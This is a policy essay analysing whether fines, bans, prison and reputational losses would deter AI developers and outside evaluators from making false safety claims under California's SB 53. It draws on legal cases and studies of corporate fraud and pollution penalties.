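Setting the penalty by the number of readers ties it to the size of the audience instead of the danger posed by the false claim. A false claim about a weapons test that only 300 specialists read could cost $750,000, while a false claim about how well a chatbot writes poems could cost hundreds of millions.

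The appeals court also removed nearly $42 million in penalties for things Ethicon's staff had said aloud, which reduced the total to $302 million. About $17.8 million of the amount removed was for meals with doctors, according to NAAG, an association of state attorneys general. The state had shown that the company trained its sales representatives to give misleading information, but could not prove what they said in any particular conversation. An AI developer could take advantage of this by keeping its written claims cautious and letting salespeople reassure customers over the phone.

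### Why harm still affects the amount

California can get a penalty without proving that anyone was hurt, but harm can affect the size of the penalty. A judge may consider how serious and persistent the misconduct was, whether it was deliberate, and how much the defendant owns. If the defendant argues that the fine is unconstitutionally excessive, the court also considers how the fine compares with the harm.

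Ethicon argued that the case was about its communications, which hadn't physically injured anyone. The appeals court called this distinction "mere semantics" and took the patients' suffering into account. A developer that lied about a weapons test before any accident could point out that there was no suffering to consider. The state's best reply would be to cite another part of the decision, where the court said Ethicon harmed all its customers, including those whose implants worked well, by depriving their doctors of important information.

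SB 53 might also reduce the penalty when California sues a developer under an older law. Courts compare a disputed fine with the penalties in similar laws, and Ethicon cited a federal medical-device law that capped penalties at $1 million. The court agreed that this favoured Ethicon, but thought the other considerations outweighed it. An AI developer could make the same argument with SB 53, whose $1 million maximum applies specifically to false statements about AI safety.

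The size of a penalty also depends on the defendant's wealth. Johnson & Johnson's final penalty was less than half of one percent of its net worth, which was more than $70.4 billion. By the same reasoning, a rich developer could face a much larger penalty than a start-up.

### When a lie costs more than the fine

A company that gets caught lying may also lose customers or have to pay more to borrow. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, tried to measure these losses for all 585 companies that the SEC and the Justice Department pursued for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged only $23.5 million per company, and more than half the companies paid no fine or settlement. But the companies lost an average of 38% of their market value when the news came out.

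Some of that fall just corrected for the false accounts. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar and about three more. Expected legal penalties explained 36 cents of the additional loss, and lost reputation explained $2.71, more than 7.5 times as much. In the study, lost reputation is the present value of lower sales and higher costs for financing and contracts.

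The researchers couldn't observe lost reputation directly. They estimated how much of the fall came from the correction to the accounts and from the legal penalties, and attributed the rest to reputation. That figure would also include any loss from investors learning that the business was badly run. But it is so much larger than the legal penalties that it would probably still exceed them even if the estimate were off by a fairly large amount.

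Lost reputation accounted for about two-thirds of the 38% fall in the value of companies with false accounts, or a quarter of a typical company's value. If false safety claims had similar effects, a developer worth $10 billion would lose about $2.5 billion in this way, and weak fines would hardly matter. A loss of $60 million, or 0.6% of the developer's value, would be a sufficient deterrent, so the damage to its reputation could be a fortieth of that caused by false accounts and still be enough.

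Companies that pollute don't seem to suffer the same loss. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that share prices fell after news of a violation, but by about as much as the company had to pay in legal penalties. Investors apparently expected the company to pay and carry on as before. According to a summary of the same title by Mirova, an investment firm, the researchers measured share prices over two days around the first press report of each of 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, then compared the losses with the fines they could document for 148 of them.

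Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the study with newer data and found smaller falls in share prices and, again, no significant loss of reputation on average. Polluters therefore mostly have legal penalties to fear, and these may be erratic. Lott, Karpoff and Rankine (1999), in *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, could explain very little of why some violations brought larger legal penalties than others.

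Who gets hurt probably explains the difference between false accounts and pollution. A supplier that learns a company has falsified its accounts will wonder whether the company can pay its bills. A customer who learns that a paper mill has poisoned a river can keep buying its paper, which is as good as before. The accounting study by Karpoff and colleagues also found that companies lost more reputation if they depended more on implicit contracts, which are unwritten understandings that a court couldn't easily enforce.

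### Which pattern would a false safety claim follow?

A developer that makes a false claim about testing whether its model could help build weapons misleads customers and investors, as it would with false financial accounts, but the hidden danger falls mostly on outsiders, as it does with pollution. A bank's security chief who doesn't care much about pathogens may still care a lot that the developer invented a test result, because she also relies on its word that it keeps her customers' data separate and doesn't train models on it. She can't easily check those promises either.

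Customers' reactions would probably depend on the kind of falsehood. If emails showed that nobody ran the test, business customers would have good reason to doubt everything else the developer said. If the developer had run the test but exaggerated how rigorous it was, most customers would dismiss the matter as a technical argument between experts. People who use a chatbot to plan holidays might not react in either case.

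A developer caught exaggerating its testing also loses little business if customers believe that every developer exaggerates, because they gain little by switching.

Four months after the Hugging Face attack, investors still reportedly valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion. This looks more like the pollution pattern, but it is weak evidence, because no court has found that OpenAI lied and nobody knows what the valuation would have been without the attack.

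A proven lie about a test would probably cost a large developer more than the fine, especially in sales to businesses, but much less than a quarter of its value. Even that modest loss could be more useful than SB 53's $1 million fine. A journalist with leaked emails may also be enough to cause it, without a court case. But a regulator can't set the amount in advance, and a developer rushing out a release can easily persuade itself that customers won't mind.

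### What an evaluator saves by cutting corners

An outside evaluator may have only a few million dollars, so it could never pay for a catastrophe that a proper test would have prevented. But the penalty, as with developers, only has to exceed what the evaluator gains by misdescribing its work, not the damage from the catastrophe.

Suppose an evaluator with $3 million in the bank charges $500,000 to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. A proper test would cost the evaluator $400,000. It saves $350,000 by having its staff spend a week typing questions instead, which costs $50,000, and then issues a report that describes the full test.

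If skipping the work raises the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 1 in 2,000, the evaluator's expected loss from damages rises by only $1,500, because it has only $3 million to lose. The threat of damages therefore gives it almost no reason to do the work. But if officials catch one false report in four, a penalty of $1.4 million cancels out what the evaluator saves by skipping the work, and the evaluator can pay that much.

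The argument fails if false reports rarely come to light. If the chance of getting caught is below about 12%, the necessary penalty is more than the $3 million the evaluator has. The argument also fails if the developer rewards lenient reports. If the false report led to more contracts with a profit of $1 million, the evaluator's total gain would be $1.35 million. The penalty would then have to be $5.4 million, even with one false report in four coming to light. It therefore matters a great deal whether an evaluator depends on the developer for future work.

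### Checkers that misdescribed their checks

Regulators have punished companies that sold checks of other companies' practices. TRUSTe sold privacy seals, which websites displayed to assure visitors that they followed certain privacy standards. It promised to recheck each website's practices every year. The FTC (2015) alleged that TRUSTe had deceived consumers by failing to do this more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. The FTC announced a settlement in 2014 and issued a final order in March 2015. It didn't have to show that any of those websites had misused anyone's data.

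TRUSTe didn't pay much. PNRC's *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014) reports that the company gave up $200,000 in profits. That is less than $200 for each missed check. If a proper check would have cost more than $200 in staff time, TRUSTe saved money by skipping the checks, even after the penalty. But the order also prohibited it from misrepresenting its certification process again, so a repeat could have cost far more.

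The FTC's case against Tested Green, settled in 2011, was simpler. The company sold environmental certificates, and the FTC alleged that it never tested the businesses that bought them and certified anyone who paid the fee. An AI evaluator that sold safety certificates without examining the models would be doing the same thing, and officials could prove it without knowing whether the models were dangerous.

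The penalties were much harsher for BF Borgers, an accounting firm that audited publicly traded companies. According to its own figures, quoted in IBJ's *National accounting firm accused of fraud affecting more than 1,500 SEC filings*, it was among the ten American audit firms with the most public clients in 2023. The SEC (2024) accused the firm and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, of falsely telling clients that its work would meet professional standards and of fabricating documents to make it appear that it had. An AI evaluator could similarly fabricate a log of questions that nobody had asked the model.

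The firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million, a total of about $9,300 for each of the more than 1,500 filings affected. The SEC also permanently suspended both from working as accountants on matters before the agency, effective immediately (Debevoise, 2024), so the firm could no longer do the work it had misdescribed.

### Bans, prison and lost accreditation

A ban can deter an evaluator that couldn't pay a larger fine, because it takes away future income. If the evaluator in the example expects a profit of $400,000 a year for ten years, those profits are worth about $2.5 million today at a 10% discount rate. The threat of losing both those profits and its $3 million would make honesty worthwhile even if only about 6% of false reports were detected, instead of 12%. A ban would have much less effect on an owner who planned to retire next year.

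The ban on BF Borgers worked because listed companies need an auditor that can practise before the SEC. AI evaluators have no equivalent licence to lose. In most places, anyone can test a model for a developer and call the result an independent evaluation. Illinois will require audits of large developers from 2028, which would give officials a reason to accredit auditors and ban dishonest ones. Without a register, a banned evaluator might reopen under another name.

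Officials may also hesitate to ban an evaluator that is hard to replace. The clients of BF Borgers had to find other auditors (White, 2024), but there are many accounting firms. Very few organisations can test whether an AI model can help someone make biological weapons, so banning one could reduce testing overall. A time-limited ban, or a ban on the individuals who signed the report, would do less damage.

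Individuals are already common targets in securities cases. The SEC charged at least one person in two-thirds of the standalone actions it filed in fiscal year 2026. It also filed 113 follow-on proceedings to bar or suspend people from parts of the securities industry, usually after a conviction or an injunction. Courts can ban someone from serving as a director or senior officer of a listed company. Such a ban could remove an executive from a listed developer, but not from a private one.

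Fines on individuals can be too small for the same reasons as fines on companies. Boeing's former chief executive paid $1 million. An executive who expects a $10 million bonus for launching a model on time, and who has a one-in-four chance of a fine that size, faces an expected cost of only $250,000.

An executive has more to fear from prison than from a fine, because nobody else can serve the sentence for her. Prosecutors have already brought criminal cases against Kubient's former chief executive and Nate's founder. Lying to a federal agency is a crime, with a sentence of up to five years in most cases, so people at an evaluator who knowingly sent the government a false report would risk prison even if the evaluator had no assets.

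Neither SB 53 nor the FTC's ban on deception carries a prison sentence, so prosecutors seeking one would have to rely on general fraud laws. They would also have to prove a deliberate lie beyond a reasonable doubt, and a careless mistake wouldn't be enough.

### Companies that can still ignore a fine

A company that is about to run out of money has little reason to fear a fine. Suppose a start-up has $30 million left and will close in six months unless it raises more. Investors will fund it only if its model has passed a safety test, and there is no time to run one. If the start-up tells the truth, its shares will be worthless. If it lies and gets the money, they will be worth $400 million. Even if it were certain to pay a $60 million fine later, the owners would be $340 million better off. If the lie didn't work, the company would close before anyone could collect much. The SEC decided not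 to fine Presto because of the company's finances, which suggests that regulators can't do much about this.

A fine can also be too small to deter a rich developer that expects enormous profits from being first. Suppose a developer believes that the leading AI company will eventually gain $1 trillion, and that three weeks of testing would lower its own chance of becoming that company by a tenth of a percentage point. The delay then costs it $1 billion in expected profit, fifty times the price of the test. If regulators catch one lie in four, the penalty would have to be about $4 billion to deter lying. The European maximum for a company with a turnover of $40 billion is less than a third of that.

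Most of that $1 billion isn't a loss to society, because if the developer falls behind, a rival wins the prize and customers get a similar product. The race therefore gives each company a large private incentive to skip a test, even though skipping it has little public benefit.

Delay weakens fines further. Johnson & Johnson and California's attorney general signed an agreement in October 2012 that paused the state's time limits for suing. The judgment became final only in February 2023, when the U.S. Supreme Court refused to hear the company's appeal (NAAG, *February Consumer Protection Article of the Month*). At a 10% discount rate, a $302 million fine paid in ten years is worth about $116 million today. A developer that expects to win or lose the race within three years might discount it far more.

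A court could do more by taking away the lead the developer gained by lying. If the developer saved three weeks by skipping the test, the court could order it to stop selling the model for at least three weeks, and until it had run the test. That would remove much of the reason for lying. But the court would have to act within weeks of the release, before customers had settled on the model and the developer had begun training its successor.
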